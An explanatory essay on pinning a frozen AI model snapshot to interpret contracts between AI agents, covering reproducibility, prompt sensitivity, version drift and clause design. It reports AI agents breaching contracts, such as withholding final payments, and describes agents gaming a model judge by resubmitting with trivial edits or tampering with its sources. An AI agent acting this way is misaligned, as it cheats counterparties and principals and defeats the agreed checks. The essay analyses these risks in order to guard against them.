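# Using a frozen AI model to fix the meaning of agreements between AI agents

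## Why an agreement between AI agents needs an agreed interpreter

A frozen interpreter is a fixed version of an AI language model that the parties to an agreement choose to settle what the agreement's words mean. They name the version when they sign and accept its reading of disputed terms until the agreement ends, even if its maker releases better models. Legal scholars, a political economist and several computer scientists worked out most of the idea in 2026 with lawsuits, betting markets and formally verified contracts in mind, so there is little direct evidence about long agreements between AI agents.

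A language model is a program that extends a text one piece at a time by calculating which piece should come next. Its behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numbers it learned in training (billions of them in larger models). An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act as well as write. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) describe agents that send documents, make payments and book services on behalf of people and organisations, called their principals.

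Developers keep training their models, and each release is a new version with new weights. A snapshot is a version whose weights no longer change. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Model IDs and versioning*, every Claude model name since the 4.6 generation refers to a single snapshot. Anthropic does not change the weights behind that name and releases any update under a new one.

### A contract for 12,000 reports

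Suppose two companies' agents make a contract in ordinary English. The supplier's agent will deliver 500 research reports a month for 24 months, and the buyer's agent will pay $40 for each one that is "free of material errors". That makes 12,000 reports and, if all of them pass, $480,000. The number, price and dates should cause little trouble, but the agents could disagree about which errors are material.

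Suppose a report gives a firm's yearly revenue as $4.1 million, and the firm's accounts show $4.14 million. The supplier's agent treats the difference as harmless rounding, but the buyer's agent considers the figure wrong because its principal uses it in a loan calculation. An error is material if it would matter to somebody who relies on the report, but the contract doesn't specify who that person is or how they use the report.

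An agent's interpretation of the contract can also change over time. Suppose the buyer moves its agent to a newer model in month nine, and that model counts a missing source as a material error when the old one did not. A report with a missing source would have earned $40 in month eight but would earn nothing in month nine, even though nobody amended the contract.

The two agents therefore add a clause saying that snapshot S judges whether a report is free of material errors. This makes S their interpreter, and its answer on each report is called a verdict. Binding the contract to S for the full 24 months is called pinning.

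Two models can interpret the same agreement differently. Arbel and Hoffman (2023), in *Generative Interpretation*, gave GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models at the time, the facts of *Stewart v. Newbury*, an old New York case about a foundry. A contractor had offered by letter to do the building work, and in a phone call he and the owner may have agreed on payment "in the usual manner". The contractor later wanted to be paid monthly, but the owner wanted to pay on completion. From the letter alone, both models put the chance that the owner had to pay monthly at 10%. When the phone call was added, GPT-4's estimate rose to 75% and Claude 2's only to 20%. With further evidence that monthly payment was the custom of the trade, the estimates were 95% and 90%. The models also disagreed about a 1924 sewage contract with New York City. GPT-4 interpreted the city's duty to enlarge the system as unlimited,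 while Claude 2 interpreted it as limited to what was reasonable.

Arbel and Hoffman warn readers to trust the direction in which such percentages move, not their size. Both models are also long out of date, and newer ones agree more. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked several models to predict it from the rest of the contract. The models were right 88% of the time, compared with 59% for experienced lawyers, and models with different training kept giving the same answer. The models' accuracy fell to about 60% where the parties had chosen something unusual.

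Predicting a missing term is a different task from judging a report, but the pattern suggests that two agents would agree on most reports and disagree about the unusual ones. Because there are so many reports, disagreement about only 2% of them would produce 240 disputes, or ten a month, with $40 at stake in each.

### Agents with a reason to disagree

Two agents can honestly read an agreement differently, and each also has money at stake in which reading prevails. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested how agents behave in this position, using a simulation called ContractSim. One model plays a customer and another plays a supplier, which sells catered meals in the main version. They bargain in free text for up to 50 rounds, then carry out the deal over 11 weeks of payments and deliveries, while prices change and ingredients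 spoil. The researchers tested every pairing of Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The models reached a contract in 159 of 162 negotiations, and 84.9% of those contracts were expected to leave both sides better off than no deal. They did worse under uncertainty, and in one of the environments with the most volatile supply, only three of the nine pairings reached contracts that benefited both sides. Without prompting, the models included no terms for what should happen if a delivery fell short.

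The models did worse at carrying out contracts. Sajja and colleagues gave each model 180 ready-made contracts to carry out with a programmed counterpart that kept its word as long as the model did. The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it was the customer, and it typically withheld the last payment once it had all the goods. Making the contracts easier to keep did not lower the rate. The rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% when the prompt forbade breaking the contract first or told the model that the two sides would deal with each other again, but profit often fell considerably as well.

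None of these breaches involved a dispute about meaning. The core terms were prices, quantities and dates, which a separate language model translated into checkable form, and a manual check found no errors in the translation. Sajja and colleagues leave arbitration to later work, but their result is still relevant to the report contract. An agent willing to withhold a payment it plainly owes can refuse more easily when payment depends on the word "material", because it can present the refusal as an interpretation of the contract. An agreed interpreter removes that excuse but does not make the agent pay, so the parties still need a way to enforce S's verdict, such as having a third party hold the money.

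### Where the proposal came from

In an article on generative interpretation, drafted in 2023 and published in the *N.Y.U. Law Review* in 2024, law professors Arbel and Hoffman proposed that judges consult language models about what the parties to a contract meant. They also argued in passing that parties should be able to choose the model themselves in their contract, so that they could clear up disputes well before litigation.

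In January 2026, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, described a full mechanism for prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. a16z crypto, which invests in the sector, published the design in *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. Hall works with the firm's research lab, so both may have an interest in the idea's success.

Prediction markets repeatedly face disputes over what their terms mean. In one market, people bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit to a particular event. He appeared at a NATO summit in what several news outlets described as a suit, and the market first resolved to "yes". Holders of UMA, a digital token that gives them a vote in such disputes, then contested the result, and it was changed to "no".

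Under Hall's design, whoever creates a market writes the question in ordinary language and specifies the dated version of the model that will judge it and the exact prompt the model will receive. A cryptographic commitment to all of this goes onto a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can secretly rewrite. Traders can inspect the model, the prompt and the permitted sources of information before they bet, and stay out if they dislike the set-up. After the event, the model runs with the recorded prompt, consults the permitted sources and returns a judgment that determines who gets paid.

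Hall expects the model to make mistakes. He says it "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable", because traders who know a model's tendencies can allow for them in the price. The supplier in the report contract could do the same. If S wrongly rejects one sound report in fifty, a price of $40.82 makes up the loss. Hall argues for this but offers no test results, and he recommends that platforms start with low-stakes contracts to build a record.

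In August 2026 Arbel and Hoffman named such terms Choice of Model clauses, after the choice-of-law clauses in which parties pick the law that governs their contract. A Choice of Model clause specifies the model, its prompts and its harness (the software and tools around the model). Their sample clause covers any dispute about an "omitted or ambiguous term". The inferences of "Model X, version Y or any successor", applied under a protocol that the parties specify, resolve the dispute "in the first instance". The words "or any successor" allow a later model to replace the named version, and "in the first instance" leaves room for a court to rule afterwards.

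Arbel and Hoffman defend their clause as an extension of long-standing legal practice. Derivatives contracts use definitions from ISDA, the derivatives trade association. Class-action settlements tie a diagnosis to one edition of the DSM, the American handbook of psychiatric disorders, and some contracts name the dictionary that governs their undefined words. Arbel and Hoffman concede that their clause is not quite like a choice-of-law clause, because it selects a method of interpretation, and that some courts may not honour it.

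In October 2026, Ciliberto and colleagues proposed the system closest to the report contract, and the parties to its contracts may themselves be agents. The system blocks an agent's action unless the agent first supplies a machine-checkable proof that the action complies with the contract. Some clauses need a judgment that "no formula gives". For those, the parties choose an "expert" at signing, such as a specific model with a specific prompt, and its verdict counts as the truth.

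### Pinning and its alternatives

The buyer and the supplier could name a model without fixing its version. This is called a floating reference, and it moves to each later version as the maker releases it. Companies already offer model names that work this way. Google changes the model behind gemini-flash-latest with every new release, after two weeks' notice by email, and according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company will regularly update the snapshot behind chat-latest. The parties can't reliably tell from a name alone whether the version is fixed. On Anthropic's own service, claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which looks just as open-ended, is one fixed snapshot.

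With a floating reference, both sides get every improvement to the model without a new negotiation, but also every deterioration. OpenAI gave the risk of deterioration as its reason for letting customers pin a version. It wrote in a 2023 blog post, quoted in the thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model* on its developer forum, that most measures had improved but "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse". In a 24-month contract, neither agent knows at signing what standard it is accepting for month 24, and the company that will decide is also not a party to the contract.

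Parties can create a floating reference by accident. Arbel and Hoffman say that a contract's reference to an undated standard ordinarily includes later revisions. They would apply the same rule to models, so parties who want the model frozen must write that down. They also cite a contract drafting manual that takes the opposite view, that the reference means the version that existed at signing. Two agents that state the version, and state that no later one replaces it, do not need to know which rule a court would follow.

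A human arbitrator can ask what the buyer wanted the report for, notice that the parties have asked the wrong question, and explain the decision. A human would often be the better choice for a single dispute over $480,000. For a dispute over a $40 report, a human is impractical, because ten minutes of reading at $240 an hour costs as much as the report. Arbel and Hoffman observed in their earlier article that the cost of bringing evidence about meaning can be significant even in arbitration, which is meant to be quick and cheap.

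Hall worries more about whether human judges can be trusted than about their cost. He argues that committees struggle to resist manipulation and to stay credibly neutral across many cases, and that token votes let people rule on contracts they have bet on. A model owns no tokens and can't be bribed, but Hall grants that it has biases. Under his design, people still decide which models to trust and what to do about obviously wrong answers.

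The parties could also try to write the clause so precisely that a program can check it without interpretation. This can cover much of an agreement. In the worked example of Ciliberto and colleagues, a travel agency's agent arranges a three-night trip for a family, and two of the constraints can be written as formulas: total commitments may not exceed 2,000 euros, and the passport may go only to the designated consulate. The remaining constraint is that every hotel must be rated at least 7 out of 10. A formula can compare a rating with 7, but it cannot produce the rating from photographs and reviews, so the expert has to.

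The report contract divides in the same way. A program can count 500 reports, check the delivery date, multiply by $40 and confirm that every table adds up. But if the agents defined a material error as any figure more than 1% away from its source, a supplier's agent could meet the definition with a report whose figures are all accurate but whose conclusion does not follow from them, and a buyer's agent could refuse a good report over a 2% error in a footnote. Ciliberto and colleagues caution that enforcement cannot repair an agreement that fails to capture what the parties wanted. A sensible draft would use formulas for the count, date and arithmetic, and ask S the one question they cannot settle, which is whether the errors in a report are material.

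## What has to be fixed besides the model's weights

The agents have left S one question about each report, which is whether its errors are material. Naming the snapshot fixes the weights, but weights alone do not produce an answer. Software has to turn the report into numbers, combine it with a question, run the calculation on a chip and pick words from the result. Written as a formula:

verdict = F(weights, tokenizer, prompt, sampling settings, tools, evidence file, software and hardware)

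Strictly defined, a frozen interpreter is F with every input held constant except the evidence file, which changes with each report. If any other input changes, the supplier cannot tell whether report 7,000 failed because it was worse than report 6,999 or because S was set up differently that day.

### Weights and tokenizer

A cryptographic hash can identify a file of weights. It is a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and SHA-256, a common choice, gives 64. Changing one weight in a model with eight billion produces a completely different string, and nobody has found a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. The buyer and the supplier can therefore write the model's hash into their contract, or several hashes if the model is split into several files, as large ones usually are. In month 20 either of them can recompute the hash from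 a copy of the model and check whether it matches.

The hash distinguishes versions of a model that share a name. Some hosts round the weights from 16 bits to 8 or 4 to save memory, and offer the result under the same public name. The rounded model usually gives similar answers, but rounding can reverse the verdict on a borderline report. The rounded file has a different hash, so the contract excludes it. The hash does not rule out rounding by software as it loads the weights, because the file on disk is unchanged.

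A hash is useful only to somebody who has the file. Companies such as Anthropic don't release the weights of their commercial models, so a contract that pins one of those models has to use the provider's name for it. Even if the name includes a date, the buyer relies on the provider's promise to keep the same weights behind it. Anthropic has commercial reasons to keep that promise, but the buyer's agent only receives text from a server, and nothing in the text shows which weights produced it.

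A provider could publish a hash of the weights without revealing them, since nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. The hash would commit the provider to one file, but the parties would still need proof that the server had loaded it. The provider could also change the software around the weights, unless it promised to freeze that too.

The tokenizer is the program that splits text into pieces, called tokens, and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. The parties would notice a completely different tokenizer because the model would produce gibberish, but a small revision is harder to spot. If a new release splits figures such as 4.14 in a different place, the same weights receive different numbers, and S may no longer treat the gap between $4.1 million and $4.14 million the same way. The tokenizer usually comes in its own file, as does the template that marks where instructions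 end and the user's text begins, so the contract needs hashes for both.

### The wording of the question

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested how much a model's answer depends on how the question is worded. They used 138 scenarios based on real insurance policies. In one, a driver's policy covers damage to "car accessories", and a minor accident damages his navigation system. They asked 15 models whether the policyholder was covered, using nine wordings meant to keep the content the same. One ended in "yes or no" and another in "no or yes". Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that the policyholder was covered, or that he was not. Two gave lettered options in opposite orders.

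A model that responded only to the content would give the same answer all nine times. But both answers appeared in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of 15 models and 138 scenarios. For Llama-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the share of scenarios judged to be covered moved by 44 percentage points when the statement it was asked to agree with changed from "covered" to "not covered". The share moved by 46 points in the version trained to follow instructions.

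The count of 2,061 makes the models look worse than they would with a sensible prompt. Some of the wordings are hard for people too, such as asking whether you disagree that somebody is not covered. Four wordings produced 67% of the answers that went against a model's own majority, but without those four, the models were still unanimous on only a third of the items. GPT-4 was more consistent than most, giving the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios.

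The models were mostly small and are all now old. The test took the verdict from the first word of the answer, so they had no chance to reason first. Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, who used fewer wordings and found GPT-5 relatively robust when it reasoned before answering, though its answers still did not track human judgments closely. The robustness is encouraging for a contract signed today, but the result covers only one model and one kind of question.

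Jonathan Choi had reached a similar conclusion by another method in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). According to Purushothama and colleagues, he took five contract scenarios from an earlier article by Arbel and Hoffman, had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each, and measured how the relative probability of the two possible answers varied. Arbel and Hoffman quote his finding that model judgments are "highly sensitive to prompt phrasing, output processing methods, and choice of model". Some of his paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so part of the variation may be reasonable. Arbel and Hoffman seem to have this paper in mind when they object that Choi used truncated scenarios and did not let the models reason, and that his human respondents varied more than the models did.

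Both studies are about courts, where sensitivity to wording lets a party rephrase a question until it gets the answer it wants. Purushothama and colleagues call this "prompt shopping". In the report contract, the same evidence is a reason to fix the prompt word for word, so that neither agent can look for a more favorable wording after signing. They can still argue over the wording beforehand, and the results can help them choose. The plain "yes or no" question accounted for 3% of the answers that went against a model's majority, while "do you disagree" accounted for 21%. The agents could also try several wordings on a sample of old reports and avoid any that give erratic results.

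Changing a prompt's formatting without changing its meaning shifted model accuracy by up to 76 percentage points in work by Melanie Sclar and colleagues, which Arbel and Hoffman cite. The contract should include the prompt as a file, with its exact spaces and line breaks. It should also include any system instructions, which a provider or host places ahead of the user's text and which the parties may never see.

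The parties also need a rule for turning S's output into a verdict. In a manual check of 1,242 responses from Llama-70B, Purushothama and colleagues found 14 that may have stated a view in words instead of choosing one of the lettered options. With one wording, the model's probability of "covered" correlated weakly with human opinion, but the answer it favoured was overwhelmingly "not covered". The same run could therefore produce opposite verdicts under a contract that pays according to the favoured answer and one that pays when the probability of "covered" passes some threshold.

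### Settings, tools and evidence

At each step a language model gives every possible next token a score, and the sampling settings determine how the software chooses among them. The main setting is temperature. If only "pass" and "fail" are in the running and "pass" leads by a score of d, then at temperature T the software chooses "pass" with this probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Suppose the score for "pass" leads by 1. With the same weights, prompt and report, the report passes 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero it should always pass, because the software always takes the token with the highest score. The parties also need to fix whether S reasons before answering, and for how long, because the follow-up study's finding that GPT-5 was robust applies to the model with reasoning switched on.

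A model with web access can change its answer because the web has changed. Arbel and Hoffman say a party should disclose a model's tools and web access, and note that a search may turn up details of the parties and their dispute. In the report contract, S might pass a report in March and fail the same report in June because the firm published corrected accounts in between. Somebody may also change a source on purpose. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets*, an article from a crypto news outlet, describes a betting market on territory in Ukraine that depended on a particular online map. Someone allegedly edited the map to influence the result. The parties can avoid this by switching off web access, or by saving a copy of every page S retrieves and treating the copies as part of the evidence.

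The contract has to specify what goes into the evidence file, even though the file is the one input that should change. In the foundry case, evidence of one phone call changed GPT-4's reading of the contract. If S receives only the report, it cannot detect that revenue was $4.14 million rather than $4.1 million. If the file also includes the firm's accounts, S can find the difference, and if it includes the buyer's loan calculation as well, S can determine whether the difference matters. The agents should agree on the documents, their order and what to leave out if the file is too long for the model. Pinning does not prevent a complete file from containing slanted evidence.

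### Why the same input can give different answers

Even with everything so far held constant and the temperature at zero, S may return different verdicts because of the software and hardware that run it, although the formula suggests that the verdict should always be the same.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives an example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because 0.1 is too small to register in the sum. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model performs billions of additions for each token, and the rounding errors slightly alter the scores for possible next tokens. This usually makes no difference, but if the scores for "pass" and "fail" differ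 by less than the rounding error, the model's answer can change. In a longer answer, one different word can alter everything that follows.

The order can change between two runs of the same question mainly because the load on the server changes, according to a September 2025 post by Horace He on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines (quoted in Willison 2025). Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how many people are using the service. The software divides its sums differently for different batch sizes. S's verdict on a report could therefore depend on how many other people were using the same server at that moment. The post challenges the usual explanation, repeated by Bankless, that a chip performs thousands of calculations at once and they finish in a slightly different order each time.

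He's diagnosis means the host can fix the problem. Thinking Machines released replacement routines that divide the sums in the same way whatever the batch size. The developers of SGLang, open-source software for running language models, built these routines into their system. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The developers ran prompts 50 times in different batches and counted the distinct outputs. In normal mode, most prompts produced between two and five, and one produced 18. In the new deterministic mode, every prompt produced one.

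Deterministic mode ran 34% slower on average. In September 2025, it did not yet work with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and are common among large open-weight models. Splitting a model across more than two chips also needed further changes. The mode works at temperatures above zero. The user supplies a number called a seed, and the same input with the same seed always gives the same output.

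In January 2026 a company called EigenAI claimed that it got identical output in all 10,000 test runs, according to Bankless. It replaced the standard mathematical libraries with its own and required everyone to use the same model of chip, because different chips can give different results for the same calculation. This suggests that a contract should name the hardware if the parties want to rerun S and get the same output.

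Eighteen different outputs can all end in the same verdict, since a model can explain a "pass" in many ways. Other studies found that verdicts change too. Arbel and Hoffman cite Berk Atil and colleagues, who repeatedly ran identical prompts under settings that should have been deterministic and saw accuracy vary by up to 15%. Purushothama and colleagues describe a study closer to the report contract, in which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave commercial models a summary of a legal case and asked which side should win. A model sometimes picked a different winner when given the same prompt again, even though it reasoned before answering.

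### Asking until the answer is yes

Random variation might seem harmless, because it should favour each side about equally often. It stops being harmless once a party can ask again. Suppose S passes a certain bad report with probability 0.2 on each run, and the supplier's agent can resubmit it until it passes. The probability that it fails n independent runs is 0.8^n, so the probability of at least one pass is:

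1 − 0.8^n

A report this bad has a 36% chance of passing at least once in two tries, 67% in five and 89% in ten. If 25 of the 500 reports in a month are this bad, S passes about five of them when it judges each report once, and about 17 when each gets five tries. The buyer then pays roughly $670 a month for bad reports instead of $200. The buyer can exploit repeated runs too. If S wrongly fails a sound report on 5% of runs, a buyer that may demand five runs and rely on any failure can reject 23% of sound reports.

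Deterministic software does not solve this on its own. It gives the same answer to the same file, but the supplier's agent can change a comma and submit the file again. Because models can be so sensitive to wording, that change may have almost the same effect as drawing a new answer at random.

As a remedy, Ciliberto and colleagues propose that the contract record each verdict its "expert" gives when asked to assess an object on certain evidence. The expert is either the model and prompt fixed at signing or a human reviewer. Anyone who asks again about the same object and evidence gets the recorded verdict instead of a new assessment.

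In their example of the family trip, a hotel needs a recorded rating of at least 7. The travel agency's agent wants to book the Hotel Belvedere because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The agent asks for a rating and gets 5. It asks again, hoping for a higher one, but still gets 5 because that is the recorded rating. It then tries the Hotel Aurora, which gets 8, and books it.

Recording the verdict keeps the chance of passing the bad report at 20%, however often the supplier asks, but it also makes a chance rejection of a sound report permanent. The parties can reduce both kinds of random error by agreeing in advance to run S five times and record the majority verdict. A report that has a 20% chance of passing each run passes at least three of five runs only 6% of the time. If one pass in five were enough, it would get through 67% of the time.

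Majority voting helps only when S is more often right than wrong. If S passes a certain kind of bad report 60% of the time, a majority of five votes passes it 68% of the time. Using several different models may not help much either, because Arbel and Hoffman found that their models' errors were strongly correlated. Their panel needed a strict majority and gave no answer on eight of 119 contracts. They advise parties who name a panel to include a rule for ties and abstentions.

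The hardest part of the remedy is deciding what counts as the same evidence. A supplier must be able to correct a real error and resubmit, but if any change to the file allows a new verdict, the supplier could get one by changing a comma. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest limiting repeated attempts and stating in the contract when new evidence allows reconsideration, though they have not tested how well such limits work. In the report contract, the agents could attach each verdict to the report's number rather than the exact file, and allow one resubmission only if the supplier has changed a figure, source or conclusion. A supplier that gets around this rule with a meaningless change has two tries, which raises the chance of its bad report being accepted from 20% to 36%.

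### What a complete pinning clause must name

For the report contract, the clause would need to name:

- the snapshot, by the hash of its weight files, or by the provider's exact version name if the weights are secret, along with the numerical precision at which it runs
- the tokenizer and the template that arranges the input, by their hashes
- the full text of the prompt and any system instructions, with the rule for turning S's output into "pass" or "fail"
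- the temperature, the seed, whether S reasons before answering, and the maximum length of its output
- the tools S may use, whether it has web access, and how the parties save anything it retrieves
- the version of the software that runs S, its deterministic setting, and the model and number of chips
- the documents in the evidence file, their order, who supplies them, and what to leave out if the file is too long
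- the number of runs for each report, the rule for combining them and breaking ties, where both agents can read the recorded verdict, and what change to a report allows a new one

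## What a frozen interpreter secures and what it leaves open

A clause that names everything on that list ties both companies to S for 24 months, even if far better models appear in the meantime. The argument for accepting this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When they sign, the parties rely on a way of reading the contract that they were able to test.
2. Later versions of the model read the same words differently.
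3. Neither party should lose by such a change, or be able to profit from it, without having agreed to it.
4. The reading should therefore stay fixed until the contract ends.

### Testing the interpreter before signing

Arbel and Hoffman argue that once parties expect courts to honour the interpreter they name, it is rational to run the draft contract through it before signing. In the report contract, the agents could give S a few hundred old reports and see which it passes.

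Suppose the agents try S on 200 reports and neither objects to any of the verdicts. If S gave objectionable verdicts at a rate r, the chance of seeing none in 200 reports would be (1 − r)^200, which drops below 5% once r is above 1.5%. The agents can therefore be fairly confident that S will give objectionable verdicts on no more than 1.5% of reports. That could still mean 180 objectionable verdicts in 12,000 reports, worth $7,200. The estimate also holds only while new reports resemble the 200 they tried.

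Three law professors, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, doubt in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that parties can secure much in advance. A model's answer depends on details such as how the question describes the dispute, and many of those details are unknown until the dispute arises. Parties who could foresee disputes that precisely could, they argue, "negotiate the anticipated disputes directly" and write the answers into the contract. This is a good objection to naming an interpreter for one large deal with a few foreseeable problems. It is weaker for the report contract, where the agents ask S the same question in the same words 12,000 times. They can test the general pattern of S's answers without foreseeing any particular report.

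Testing also changes what it means when a contract doesn't mention something. Arbel and Hoffman distinguish three reasons for such a silence. The parties may have overlooked the point, or agreed about it and thought it not worth writing down, or disagreed and left it open to save the deal. Courts mostly treat these alike because they can't reliably tell them apart. If the parties have run the contract through a model and seen how it would fill each gap, they are less likely to have overlooked anything, so the remaining silences are more likely to be deliberate.

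Suppose the tests show that S passes reports with a missing source, and the draft contract doesn't mention sources. If the buyer accepts this and signs without raising it, it has endorsed S's answer. Arbel and Hoffman compare this to incorporating an outside document by reference. But the buyer may dislike the answer and say nothing, because raising the point would reopen negotiation over the $40 price and it hopes that few reports will lack a source. Its silence is then strategic, and S's answer is the one it did not want to agree to. In *Contract MadLibs*, a blog post about the research, Hoffman writes that enforcing the answer in such a case looks like "awarding the pot to whoever liked the machine's guess".

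Some lawyers would enforce it anyway, because a party that dislikes a legal default but signs without changing it is still bound by that default. Others would turn to doctrines for parties who never really agreed, such as the duty of good faith. A court would first have to determine which kind of silence it faced by asking what the parties ran, what the model predicted, and whether anyone raised the point and then dropped it. Agents could record this more easily than human negotiators, but rules limiting evidence about negotiations might keep some of the record out of court.

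The buyer in the report contract has a weaker complaint than this suggests, because it expressly agreed that S would determine which errors are material. The case is harder if only the supplier has tested S. Its agent could run S privately on thousands of invented reports, discover that S ignores missing sources, and keep quiet. The supplier would then be leaving the issue unmentioned on purpose, while the buyer had merely overlooked it. The agents can reduce the problem by testing S together and exchanging results, but if S is publicly available, neither can stop the other from running private tests as well.

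Parties who test a draft agreement on a model have a reason to pin the version, because a test of one version is weak evidence of another's verdicts. Arbel and Hoffman's sample clause is in tension with this, since it allows "any successor" to replace the named version. Parties who tested the draft on version Y and liked the result have approved version Y's answers without seeing its successor's.

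### How much versions differ

The most direct evidence that versions differ comes from Kleros, an online platform where crowdsourced jurors decide disputes. In July 2026, Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* reported an experiment with 99 real disputes from Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange that sends some of its customers' claims to Kleros. The claims concerned unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges. The experimenters gave each model the same instruction files and the same decision rules that the human jurors had received.

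Of 99 disputes, ChatGPT 5.5 decided three for the consumer and Claude Opus 4.7 decided 14, which was closer to the human jurors' results. The next version, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with Opus 4.7 on 88 of the same disputes. It decided against the consumer in ten of the other 11 and for the consumer in one.

| | Consumer wins under Opus 4.8 | Platform wins under Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Consumer wins under Opus 4.7** | 4 | 10 |
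| **Platform wins under Opus 4.7** | 1 | 84 |

Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 agreed on 89% of disputes, and the platform won nearly all of those. Of the 14 consumers who won under Opus 4.7, only four also won under Opus 4.8.

Some verdicts might have changed on a second run even without a new version. But if the two versions behaved alike and differed only by chance, each change would be equally likely to favour either side. Of the 2^11 possible ways for 11 changes to fall, 12 give the platform at least ten, and another 12 give the consumers at least ten. The probability of a result this one-sided is therefore:

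p = 24 / 2^11 ≈ 0.012

Chance alone would produce it about once in 85 such comparisons (a probability of 0.012), which is fairly strong evidence that Opus 4.8 leans further towards the platform. It doesn't show how many of the 11 changed verdicts were due to the new version. The article mentions no repeat runs of either version. If Opus 4.7 had judged the 99 disputes twice, it might have disagreed with itself on several of them. Without knowing how many, nobody can say whether a particular consumer lost because of the new version or because of random variation between runs. The calculation also assumes that the model judged each dispute separately. If it handled many in one session, an early conclusion about the burden of proof could have influenced later verdicts, and the evidence would be weaker than 0.012 suggests.

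In their article, Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean reject random drift as the reason the models ruled differently, based on the explanations the models gave. Opus 4.8 was stricter than Opus 4.7 in requiring customers to prove their claims from the documents they had submitted, and it read ambiguous contract terms in the platform's favour. In one dispute, somebody had charged about $60 to a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon had no evidence linking the charge to the customer. Opus 4.7 found a strong case of fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defence was weak, but held that the customer still had the burden of proof.

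The explanations fit the numbers, but the reasons a model states are not always the ones that produced its verdict. Arbel and Hoffman cite work by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which, in most settings, reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it in fewer than 20% of cases.

Ast founded Kleros and is its chief executive, George directs its research and Dean sits on its supervisory board. Kleros decides disputes with panels of jurors, and the article recommends panels of models, so all three authors have an interest in showing that a single model is a risky judge. They have published their data, so others can check the counts, but the counts don't establish which version was right. Requiring claimants to prove their case is an ordinary legal rule, so Opus 4.8 may have corrected a mistake.

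Grimmelmann and colleagues give an older example, from a Florida divorce. A prenuptial agreement measured the length of the marriage up to the date when either spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn her filing and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which date counted. Arbel and Hoffman had tested the question on an OpenAI model, which favored "second" over "first" by more than 100 to 1. OpenAI had withdrawn that model by the time Grimmelmann and colleagues repeated the test, and a later version favored "first" by more than 2 to 1. The later result reversed when the answer was phrased slightly differently, so wording may explain part of the gap. Both models are long obsolete.

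The amount at stake in the report contract depends on whether changes between versions are scattered or systematic. If a new version made scattered changes to 11% of the verdicts on the 240 reports that the agents might dispute, it would affect about 27 reports, worth $1,080. If one report in ten lacks a source, and a version adopted in month nine starts to fail every such report, the supplier loses $2,000 a month for 16 months, or $32,000. The disputes at Lemon look more like the second case, because most of the changes went the same way and the explanations point to a single rule about proof.

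### Who should bear the change

If a supplier loses $32,000 to the buyer because a software company released a new model, neither has done anything to deserve that result. But contracts often expose people to changes they don't control, such as fuel prices and court rulings. If neither agent can tell at signing which side later versions will favor, the risk is the same for both, and they could reasonably accept it in return for a better interpreter.

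The effect of a change of model version doesn't average out over 12,000 reports, because a new version can apply the same new rule to every report that follows. The change also stops being a fair gamble once one party learns what is coming. A supplier that learns that next month's version is more lenient about missing sources can hold back its weakest reports until then. A buyer that expects a stricter version can delay its requests for verdicts. Pinning removes the advantage of the party that follows model releases more closely.

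Corrections are harder to reconcile with the premise. Suppose S mistakenly passes reports with missing sources, and both companies would have said at signing that such reports should fail. Under a later version that fails them, the supplier would lose only money it should not have received, whereas pinning S lets the supplier keep that money.

The premise is also weaker when one party writes the whole contract. Ast, George and Dean point out that a company that knows a model version tends to rule in its favor has a strong incentive to name that version in its terms. Pinning the version would then preserve the company's unfair advantage for as long as the contract lasts. Pinning works best when both parties can test the model and refuse it.

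Even if all three premises hold, they support a slightly less rigid conclusion, which is that S should stay in place unless every party agrees to replace it. Two companies that both prefer a newer version can amend the contract to adopt it without wronging anybody.

### The same procedure, the correct reading and a shared understanding

A pinned S gives the parties the same verdict procedure throughout the contract. If the supplier submitted the same report with the same evidence in month 1 and month 24, the report would get the same treatment both times. This consistency is valuable, but the parties could easily mistake it for two other things they might want.

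A frozen interpreter S doesn't guarantee a correct reading, meaning a verdict that matches what the parties agreed to when they wrote "material". S can be wrong in the same way every time. It also doesn't guarantee a shared understanding, in which both agents expect the same verdict because they mean the same thing by the word. The supplier's agent might think that only wrong figures count as material, and the buyer's that missing sources count too. As long as every report has its sources, both can accept S's verdicts for two years without discovering that they disagree.

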